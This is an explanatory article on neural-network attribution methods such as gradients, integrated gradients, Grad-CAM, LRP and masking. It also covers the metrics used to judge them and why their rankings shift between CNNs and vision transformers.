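# Why Explanation Methods Fail to Transfer Between Model Classes, and How to Test Transfer with Known Reasoning

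## What do attribution methods compute, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

A neural network that classifies images computes a score for each class from pixel values, in too many arithmetic steps for anyone to follow by reading the weights. An attribution method explains a single output of a trained network by scoring how much each part of the input, such as a pixel, image patch or word, contributed to that output. For an image, the scores can be drawn over it as a heatmap. People use heatmaps to debug classifiers and to show doctors which part of a scan led to a prediction.

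Most of the best-known attribution methods date from 2017 or earlier, when convolutional networks dominated computer vision, and their inventors judged them largely by how the heatmaps looked on photographs. Vision transformers have since replaced convolutional networks in much of that field, and practitioners now run the same methods on transformers and on text and time-series data. The formulas still produce a heatmap in most of these settings, but whether it is correct depends on whether the network satisfies the assumptions behind each formula.

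*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) formally defines attribution for a network that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ and produces one score per class. The score for a chosen class is $f(x)$, usually the value before the last step that turns scores into probabilities. An attribution method returns a vector $(R_1, \dots, R_N)$, where $R_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $f(x)$. A positive $R_i$ counts as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it. The definition doesn't specify how to measure "contribution", and the methods measure it differently.

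### The networks

A convolutional network (CNN) builds features from small neighbourhoods of the image, layer by layer. Its last convolutional layer outputs a stack of feature maps $A^1, \dots, A^K$. Each map is a coarse grid, perhaps 7×7 or 14×14, that records how strongly one visual pattern is present at each location. In many CNNs very little happens after that. Global average pooling replaces each map with its mean over the $Z$ grid positions, and the class score is a weighted sum of those means:

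$$f(x) = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

Every position in the final grid therefore adds its own amount to the score, with the same weights everywhere.

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, its token. It also puts one extra learned token, the class token, at the front of the sequence. Each layer then mixes the tokens by attention. From every token the layer computes a query, a key and a value; stacked up, these form the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The layer's output is

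$$O = AV, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(QK^\top / \sqrt{d}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. The softmax turns each row of $A$ into positive weights that sum to one, so each token receives a weighted average of the values of all tokens, near or far. At the end the classifier reads only the class token. The patch tokens affect the score through what they passed to it earlier.

Softmax attention computes a weight for every pair of tokens, which takes a lot of computation for large images. Linear attention drops the softmax, applies a simple function $\varphi$ to queries and keys, and multiplies the keys and values first, giving $\varphi(Q)\,(\varphi(K)^\top V)$. Computation then grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and the model never computes the table of pairwise weights, though each location still receives information from the whole image. Many recent transformers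 also have no class token. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tests seven transformers, and only the original ViT design has one.

### The methods

The simplest attribution is the gradient, $R_i = \partial f / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes when $x_i$ changes slightly. Gradient×input multiplies that rate by the value present in the input:

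$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Ancona and colleagues show the difference with a model that predicts capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go to the second investment. But if someone has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, gradient×input gives 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the capital came from the first. Both results are correct answers to different questions, but heatmaps are seldom labeled with the question they answer.

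Gradients fail where a function flattens out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is the common network operation that sets negative values to zero. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, yet at $x = 2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero and $x$ gets no credit. Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, which stands for the absence of information, to the real input:

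$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so $x$ receives the full credit of 1. IG scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, which is a form of conservation, the property that scores add up to the output being explained. However, the scores depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, any black pixel gets a score of exactly zero, however much the network relied on that pixel being black.

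Grad-CAM works on the last feature maps of a CNN instead of on pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute one weight per feature map, the average gradient over all its positions, and add the maps up with those weights:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The final ReLU keeps only locations with positive values, which count as evidence for the class, and software then enlarges the coarse grid $L$ to the size of the image. The method is well justified in a CNN with global average pooling, because the gradient is the same at every position, $\alpha_k$ equals $w_k / Z$, and the map before the ReLU splits the class score exactly by location (leaving aside any constant term). In networks with more complicated processing after the last feature maps, the formula is an approximation,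 and the map doesn't show how accurate it is.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output and hands the score back through the network, one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, ask that the total "relevance" stay the same from each layer to the next. Suppose neuron $j$ receives $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ from each neuron $i$ below it, plus a constant bias $b_j$, for a total of $z_j$. The basic epsilon rule returns relevance to the lower neurons in proportion to what they sent up:

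$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by values near zero. Both $\varepsilon$ and the bias absorb a little relevance, so conservation holds only approximately in practice. Ancona and colleagues prove that the rule gives the same scores as gradient×input in a network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, if $\varepsilon$ is negligible.

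Masking methods need no access to the inside of the network. They hide parts of the input and record what happens to the score. Occlusion hides one part $p$ at a time and reports the drop, $R_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } p)$. RISE draws thousands of random masks and gives each pixel the average score over the masks that leave it visible. LIME fits a small linear model to the network's scores on masked copies, counting copies close to the original more heavily, and uses the coefficients as attributions. Shapley values come from game theory. Imagine revealing the parts one by one in a random order, and note how much the score changes when part $i$ appears; its Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders:

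$$R_i = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ v(\text{parts before } i, \text{ and } i) - v(\text{parts before } i) \big]$$

Here $v$ is the network's score when only the listed parts are visible. An exact calculation needs $2^N$ evaluations, so for images people usually estimate the average by sampling. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that occlusion is one term of this average, the case where part $i$ is added last.

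All masking methods must replace what they hide with something, such as a grey square. The replacement is itself an image feature, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score may drop merely because the network wasn't trained on such images. The attribution map also depends on the size of the hidden region. When Ancona and colleagues occluded the same photograph with patches of different sizes, the map concentrated on the main subject only for the larger patches.

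### Two small functions

The function $f = 2a + b$ outputs 7 at $a = 2$, $b = 3$, and the baseline is zero for both inputs. Gradient×input gives 2·2 = 4 for $a$ and 3 for $b$. IG gives the same scores because the slopes are constant, so averaging them along a line doesn't change them. Hiding $a$ lowers the output by 4 and hiding $b$ lowers it by 3, in either order, so occlusion and Shapley values are also 4 and 3. The epsilon rule assigns 4/7 of the output to $a$ and 3/7 to $b$, which again gives 4 and 3, and LIME recovers the same coefficients if its fit has no penalty term. RISE ranks the inputs in the same order, but with masks that hide each input half the time, its scores are 5.5 and 5 because it doesn't subtract the score for the hidden case. This agreement is special to linear functions. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient×input, IG, the epsilon rule and occlusion account exactly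 for the removal of every possible subset of inputs only when the model behaves linearly, and that the four methods then coincide.

Now take $f = a \cdot b$ at the same point. The output is 6.

| Method | Scores of a and b for 2a + b | Scores of a and b for a·b | Sum for a·b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 4 and 3 | 6 and 6 | 12 |
| Occlusion | 4 and 3 | 6 and 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 6 |
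| Shapley values | 4 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 4 and 3 | no rule for products | – |

The slope in $a$ is the current value of $b$, which is 3. Gradient×input multiplies this by the value of $a$, which is 2, and so credits $a$ with 6, the entire product. It credits $b$ with 6 as well, so the scores sum to 12 for an output of 6. IG avoids this double counting because it averages the slopes along the line from the baseline to the input, and both factors grow together along that line. At fraction $\alpha$ of the way, $b$ is only $3\alpha$, so the slope in $a$ averages 1.5 and $a$ receives 3. The slope in $b$ averages 1 over a distance of 3, so $b$ also receives 3.

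The scores of 6 and 6 correctly measure how much the output would fall if either factor alone were set to zero, which is why occlusion gives them too. As a division of the output, however, they count the product twice, which is misleading when a function combines products and sums. Let $f = a \cdot b + c$, with $a \cdot b = 6$ and $c = 8$, so the output is 14. Gradient×input assigns a total of 12 to $a$ and $b$ and 8 to $c$, so a heatmap would show the pair as the main cause. IG assigns 6 to the pair and 8 to $c$.

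This rarely comes up in a CNN, because a convolution multiplies activations by trained weights, which are constants when the network runs, and not by other activations. In a ReLU network without bias terms, gradient×input sums exactly to the output. (Sarpong and Commey list the method as complete only for linear models, which is too strict.) Attention does multiply activations by each other. In $AV$ the attention weights and the values both depend on the image, and inside the softmax the queries multiply the keys. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) proves that a standard way of propagating relevance conserves the total when a layer adds two quantities, but gives each factor the full total when the layer multiplies them, which causes the doubling in the example. For gradient×input, *XAI for Transformers* (2022) traces the loss of conservation to the attention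 heads and to LayerNorm, a rescaling step that transformers apply to each token. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes LRP variants that restore conservation in the product by giving each factor half the total, which yields 3 and 3 in the example. Recurrent networks with multiplicative gates have a similar problem. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares activations with those at a baseline, lost conservation on these networks and stopped giving meaningful results.

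Requiring scores to add up to the right total rules out some bad attributions, but it doesn't show that a method is correct. Moving the baseline in the product example from (0, 0) to (2, 0) changes IG's scores to 0 for $a$ and 6 for $b$, which still have the right sum. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues note that IG assigns everything to $x_1$, whereas Shapley values give each input ½, and they call the preference between the two somewhat subjective. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that conserves relevance but gives every input's score the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count as evidence against the prediction.

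### Plausible and faithful

People usually judge a heatmap by whether it makes sense to them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes this plausibility from faithfulness, which matters for checking a model. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. It can be one without the other. If a classifier recognises cows by the green pasture around them, a heatmap that highlights the cow is plausible but unfaithful. A heatmap that highlights the grass is faithful but looks wrong, and only this one would help an engineer find the fault.

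Ancona and colleagues observe that judging attribution methods by eye favours those that match the viewer's expectations, possibly over methods that follow the network more closely. Measuring faithfulness is harder because nobody can read a model's reasoning directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

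### What "transfer" can mean

The claim that an attribution method "works on transformers" may mean that the method runs on them, that it still outperforms other methods there, or that its heatmaps highlight what the network used.

The weakest of these claims is that a method runs at all, and even that fails fairly often. LRP needs a propagation rule for each kind of module. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) calls this practice unsustainable because there is no limit to the kinds of module people can invent, and it proposes rules for elementary operations instead. The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues covers thirteen methods and eight networks, but the two methods that work through attention matrices applied to only one network, the original ViT. The published software for one of them, the transformer version of LRP, had no rules for the newer attention designs. Gradient and mask methods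 run on practically any network, though this is not evidence that their results are good.

Most comparative studies measure rank by scoring several methods on each network and checking whether the same ones come out on top. Nishankar and colleagues ranked methods by how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object, and found a mean rank correlation of 0.35 between networks, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. This is useful to anyone who picks a method from a CNN leaderboard. But a method can rank first on two networks and be wrong on both if its competitors are worse. Any flaw in the score also affects the ranking.

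"Transfer" without qualification should mean that a method's heatmaps still point to what the network used on a new model class, since only this claim concerns correctness. If a CNN recognises zebras by their stripes and a transformer recognises them by their outline, a correct method must produce different heatmaps for the two. A method that fails on the transformer could also produce different heatmaps, so the heatmaps alone cannot show whether the method transferred. Testing this requires a network with known reasoning, meaning that we have established, independently of any heatmap, which input features determine its output and what rule combines them. We can establish this by construction or by checked interventions.

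### Relevance mass

Given a region $G$ of the input where the attribution ought to fall, the most common measure of success is the share of the total that does fall there:

$$\text{relevance mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} R_i}{\sum_{i} R_i}$$

The share of attribution that falls inside the region has several names. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) call it relevance mass accuracy in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) calls it the attribution focus level, and Nishankar and colleagues call it the energy-based pointing game. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports the complement, the share outside the region, as a false positive attribution rate. The measure is not limited to images, and *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for time series, applies it to time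 steps.

The formula for relevance mass assumes scores without negative signs, so an evaluator must first take absolute values, discard the negative part or square the scores, and combine the colour channels of each pixel. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of doing this and reported the best result for each method, so their figures are best cases. Figures from studies with different conventions are not strictly comparable. The level expected by chance also depends on the size of the region. A heatmap that spreads its scores evenly has a relevance mass equal to the region's share of the image, which averages 0.18 for the object outlines that Nishankar and colleagues used. A value of 0.5 is well above chance for those outlines, but it is what an even heatmap would score on a region that fills half the image.

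The choice of $G$ matters more than either. Studies on photographs usually use the outline of the labelled object as $G$, so relevance mass measures how well a method finds objects. It measures correctness only when $G$ contains what determined the network's output. A perfectly faithful heatmap of the pasture classifier would score close to zero against the outline of the cow.

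## Why does a plausible heatmap on a natural image prove so little?

If a heatmap covers the cow in a photograph, that is weak evidence that the map is faithful, because maps made without any information about the network often cover the object too.

### Pointing at the centre and tracing edges

Nishankar and colleagues ranked methods using the pointing game, which measures how often a heatmap's highest point falls on the object. According to *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), the evaluator computes a separate heatmap for each object class in the image.

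Photographers usually put their subject near the middle and let it fill much of the frame, so always pointing at the centre does quite well in the pointing game. In *CAMERAS* (2021), this rule scored 69.6% on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of labelled photographs, and 27.8% on COCO, where objects are smaller. A method that scores 75% on PASCAL VOC beats the rule by only 5.4 points, which shows very little. On "difficult" images, the rule scored 42.4% on PASCAL VOC and 19.5% on COCO. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) defines these as images with at least two object classes and a target that covers less than a quarter of the picture. The pointing game is also nearly saturated in the 2026 cross-architecture benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues.

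Edges cause a similar problem. An edge detector is a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that its output looks strikingly like the heatmaps of some attribution methods. The closest match was Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back to the input.

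They trace the resemblance to convolution itself. Take a network that slides one 3×3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Its gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k,l \in \{-1,0,1\}} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 wherever the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform region all pixels have the same pattern of active ReLUs around them, so the gradient is constant. It changes where the pattern changes, which is mostly at edges. This happens even if $w$ is random, so the outline of a cow in a heatmap doesn't show that the network learned anything about cows.

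In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) measured how similar a method's maps are for the correct class and for a random other class, where 1 means identical. They also hid random sets of pixels and correlated the drop in output with the attribution those pixels had received.

| Method | Pointing game | Similarity between classes | Correlation with output drop |
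|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| IG averaged over 16 noise baselines | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

Deconvolution is a predecessor of Guided Backprop, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM. The first three rows come from ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, while the last row's average also includes a vision transformer. Guided Grad-CAM has the best pointing score of the four. The last column relies on masking, which has its own problems, but the similarity between classes does not. If a map barely changes when we compute it for a different class, it can't explain why the network chose the original class.

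### The object is the wrong answer key

Suppose a network relies on the object in 80 of 100 photographs and on the background in the other 20. A perfect attribution method would put its highest point on the object 80 times. A method that ignored the network and just found objects would do so 100 times and score higher. Scoring heatmaps against the object therefore confuses whether the network relies on the object with whether the heatmap shows what the network relies on. A lower hit rate on a transformer than on a CNN doesn't show that the method failed on the transformer, since the transformer may rely on the background more often.

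*Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) concedes that a method can only be as good at the pointing game as the classifier behind it, but still defends the game. If existing methods already score highly, the classifier probably does base many of its decisions on the objects, so a new method that scores much worse is suspect. I think this argument supports using the game to find suspicious methods but not to rank the good ones, since centre-pointing and edge-tracing also score highly.

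### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that don't require knowing the correct heatmap. Their parameter randomisation test compares a method's heatmaps before and after replacing trained weights with random ones, both cumulatively from the output layer down to the input and one layer at a time. If the map stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the network learned. Their label randomisation test shuffles the training labels and trains a second network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network performs at chance on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

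The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed as the weights were randomized. IG and gradient×input gave mixed results. The signs of their scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the bird in the test photograph remained visible. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image appears in the map whatever the gradient is.

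Any method that is supposed to explain learned behaviour must pass this test, but passing doesn't show that its heatmaps are correct. The test only checks whether a map depends on the weights, and a wrong map can depend on them too. Suppose we flip all of a correct method's heatmaps left to right. Every map now points to the wrong side of the image, but the rank correlation between the maps of the trained and the random network is unchanged, because both maps were flipped in the same way.

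Noise does even better. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, looked at structural similarity (SSIM), one of the measures used to compare maps. For patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps, it contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have zero covariance, so they count as very different and pass easily. This favours noisy methods such as the plain gradient.

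Their other objection concerns the stages at which only the upper layers are random. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the grass blank both times. Some similarity is therefore correct. In their experiments Guided Backprop and several LRP variants did badly under randomisation but clearly beat the gradient, gradient×input and IG when they occluded image regions. (The known-answer tests by Arras and colleagues also conflict with the randomisation results.)

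Whether a method passes also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backprop passed on these. The choice of similarity measure can also decide the outcome. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one transformer's built-in heatmap kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, which suggests a failure, while the overlap between the top tenth of patches fell to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that LIME maps on a CNN and a ViT kept their local structure after randomisation while the ranking of pixels changed. LIME scores groups of neighbouring pixels, and the software computes these groups from the image alone.

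### Deleting and inserting pixels

The usual replacement for visual judgement is to change the image and see whether the output responds as the heatmap predicts. Deletion removes pixels from the highest score to the lowest and records the network's output after each step. With $x_{-k}$ for the image without its top $k$ pixels,

$$\text{deletion score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x_{-k})$$

A low deletion score is good, because removing important pixels should make the output drop sharply early on. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a high score is good. Both tests assume that the output changes because information disappeared or returned.

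Deleting pixels often lowers a network's accuracy mainly because the damaged images are unlike those it was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. So most of the information was still there, and most of the original drop came from showing the network a kind of image it had never seen. A deletion curve can't separate this effect from the loss of important pixels.

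The replacement value also partly determines which method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Back to the Baseline* for a linear model $f = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Setting feature $i$ to zero removes $w_i x_i$, so gradient×input, IG, RISE and occlusion give the best deletion order. Adding uniform noise instead changes the output in proportion to $w_i$, so the plain gradient is optimal. These are the two correct answers from the investment example, but a leaderboard would rank one method above the other.

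On a ResNet-50 and a ViT, deletion rankings of real methods changed a lot depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. Insertion rankings were steadier, but for a bad reason: about 80% of the score came from steps where the image was still far from anything in the training data, so the metric favors whichever method makes the image look normal again soonest.

Using one ranking for every number of pixels also assumes that the best set of each size contains the next smaller best set. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that if this holds, the ranking with the best insertion score also gives the best set of pixels at every size. Products can violate this assumption. For $f = a \cdot b + c$ with $a \cdot b = 6$, $c = 4$ and zero as the replacement, the best single input is $c$ but the best pair is $a$ and $b$, so no ranking can give both.

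Møller and colleagues train a network to produce heatmaps that optimise these curves directly, which they argue is worthwhile only if the curves measure something desirable. I expect more methods of this kind. Such methods make the metric less useful as independent evidence, because a good score may show only that the training worked.

Applied work is often less careful. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a deletion score of 0.081 for Grad-CAM against 0.211 for random deletion, and takes this as confirmation that the network relies on the highlighted region. But deletion guided by Grad-CAM removes a compact region, while random deletion removes scattered pixels whose neighbours carry much of the same information. Deleting a compact blob at the centre of the image, or the outline of the hand, would have been a more informative comparison.

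### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues designed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to deal with unfamiliar images. They rank the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the mean colour, and train networks from scratch on the modified images. If the method is good, accuracy should fall sharply even after retraining. On three image datasets, the gradient, IG and Guided Backprop never beat random rankings and usually did worse. Two variants did far better. One averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and the other takes the variance of the gradients across those copies.

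Retraining solves one problem but changes what the test measures, because the new network can use clues that the old one ignored. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, therefore argue that ROAR measures which pixels are informative in the data, and they leave it out of their benchmark. If a cow classifier used only the pasture, a perfect method would mark the pasture for deletion, the retrained network would learn to recognise the cow, and accuracy might hardly fall. The deleted pixels can also form a cow-shaped hole, which is itself a clue to the label.

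ROAR also seems to give better scores to smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that blurring its own method's maps made its ROAR result as good as Grad-CAM's. This makes sense if neighbouring pixels are redundant, since only deleting a compact region removes every copy of the information. The poor results for IG and the gradient may therefore be partly due to their scattered maps.

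### Deleting one patch at a time

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) make a smaller change to the image. They divide it into 16 patches, delete one at a time and record the drop in the class score. Each method's result is the rank correlation between these drops and the total attribution in each patch. They first fine-tune the network on training images, half of which have one random patch missing, so that it has been trained on images like the altered ones. The choice of patch doesn't depend on the image or its label, so the position of the missing patch reveals nothing about the class, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to test every method.

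Fine-tuning matters even for such small holes. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy on images missing their most damaging patch from 41.9% to 54.0%, while barely changing accuracy on whole images. The ranking of methods was very stable across replacements, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.99. The best general-purpose method, IG with a uniform baseline, reached only 0.25 on ResNet-50.

I find this the most convincing of the masking protocols here. It uses rank correlation within each image, so a network's overall confidence doesn't distort comparisons between networks. But it defines a patch's true importance as the effect of occluding it, so a method that deleted the same 16 patches would score a perfect 1 by construction. If two patches each suffice for the prediction, deleting either one changes little, and the protocol counts both as unimportant. Most methods scored lower on a ViT than on ResNet-50,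 but this may be because the methods are worse there or because the ViT combines patches in ways that single deletions miss.

### Results that change with the dataset

Even a sound metric measures how well a method does only on the images tested. Gevaert and colleagues tested 14 methods on eight datasets, from small grey digits to full-size photographs. Their clearest example compares DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, a version that averages over several baselines and takes more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better on 60–80% of images by most metrics. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, the difference was much smaller, and on the MNIST digits DeepLIFT scored better on most images by almost every metric. The networks also differed between these datasets, so we can't attribute the reversal to the images alone. Either way, someone choosing a method from a published leaderboard can't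 assume that the ranking will hold for their own images and network. Gevaert and colleagues also found mostly low correlations between metrics, which suggests that the metrics measure different things.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a more extreme change of task. Several methods beat a random baseline on ordinary object photographs, but the result was negative for detectors of AI-generated images, where the evidence is a faint texture spread over the whole picture. Masks that look unnatural are often fixed by filling the hole with a generative model, but that is useless here because it adds the trace that the detector is meant to detect.

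### When plausibility and proxies are still useful

For some purposes, it matters that a person can make sense of a heatmap. An ecologist who uses a classifier to count seals wants to know whether it responds to the seal or to the ice. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of wildlife monitoring, reports both how much attribution falls on the animal and how much the network's confidence drops after changes to the image. This is sensible as long as the two numbers stay separate. A heatmap that highlights the ice is then a reason to look for a fault, which may be in the classifier or in the map. *Less is More* (2025) argues instead that objective faithfulness metrics should replace human judgement altogether. Its case is weakened by the disagreement between those metrics. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that they often disagree, and that a blatantly incorrect map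 called Fake-CAM can outscore leading methods on some of them.

Still, for most networks in use, nobody knows which features determine the output, so proxy metrics are the only measures available. They are more reliable for rejecting methods than for choosing the best one. If a heatmap doesn't depend on the network's weights, or predicts the effect of deletions no better than an edge detector does, we have good reason to distrust it even without knowing the correct explanation. Gevaert and colleagues recommend running such comparisons on one's own data, with a pilot study to find metrics that rank methods consistently across images.

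## Do rankings of methods survive a change of architecture or image type?

People who need an attribution method tend to pick one that did well in a published comparison, and most of those comparisons used CNNs and photographs. Several benchmarks from 2024 to 2026 compare methods on transformers, medical scans and 3D data, and the earlier rankings hold only in part. Many of the clearest changes involve Grad-CAM and its relatives. Changing the type of data can also reorder the methods, even when the architecture stays the same.

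### Eight networks, one set of photographs

Nishankar and colleagues compared the methods across different networks using the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object masks. They applied each method to the class the network predicted. Before scoring, they converted every heatmap to absolute values and rescaled it to a range of 0 to 1.

ResNet-50 is the only pure CNN among the eight networks, and ViT-B/16 uses the original ViT design. The others change the attention step, mostly to save computation. Swin-B restricts attention to small windows, PVT-v2 shrinks the keys and values, MaxViT-S combines local blocks with a sparse grid over the whole image, and MobileViT-v2 mixes attention with convolutions. Two sizes of EfficientViT, B1 and B2, use linear attention.

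The eleven methods that run on all eight networks include Grad-CAM++, SmoothGrad and VarGrad. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each location separately. SmoothGrad and VarGrad both compute gradients for many noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad averages these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance.

In the pointing game, Grad-CAM hit the object's box on 98% of images with ResNet-50 and 93% with ViT-B/16, but only 55% with EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM++ fell from 97% on ResNet-50 to 49% on ViT-B/16. The 55% and 49% results are worse than chance, since a random point hit the box 61% of the time.

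To measure how far the whole ranking changed, the evaluators computed Spearman's rank correlation for each pair of networks. For $n$ methods it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_m$ is the difference between method $m$'s ranks on the two networks. The average over all pairs was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. Shuffled rankings gave an average of zero, so some of the order does carry over. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 the correlation was only 0.17.

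A few large moves can bring the average $\rho$ down to 0.35 without a thorough reshuffle. Suppose one of ten methods drops from first place to last and the other nine keep their order. Each of the nine moves up one place, so the squared rank differences add up to 81 + 9 = 90, and $\rho$ falls from 1 to 0.45. Grad-CAM drops from first to last between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 in a plot of ten methods.

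Near-ties lower the correlation too. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored between 0.92 and 0.98. With 1,000 images, a score of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.007, so neighbouring methods could easily swap ranks on a new sample of photographs.

The scores are close together because the box around the object covers 59% of the image on average, so almost any compact, central heatmap has its peak inside the box. Grad-CAM reached a perfect 1.00 on three of the networks, which shows only that the highest pixel in its maps was always inside the box, not that the maps trace the object.

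### Exact masks instead of boxes

For six methods, Nishankar and colleagues also computed relevance mass inside the exact masks, where an even heatmap scores 0.18.

| Network | Grad-CAM, peak in box | Grad-CAM, mass in mask | VarGrad, peak in box | VarGrad, mass in mask | Gradient, mass in mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
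| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

No method had a relevance mass above 0.60 on any network. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM has a perfect pointing score but a relevance mass of 0.51, so about half of its attribution lies outside the object. Low resolution explains some of this. Grad-CAM computes a 7×7 grid on this network, and each cell becomes a block 32 pixels wide, which extends past the object's outline even when the location is right. Grad-CAM also loses most of its lead on this measure, and VarGrad equals or beats it on five of the eight networks.

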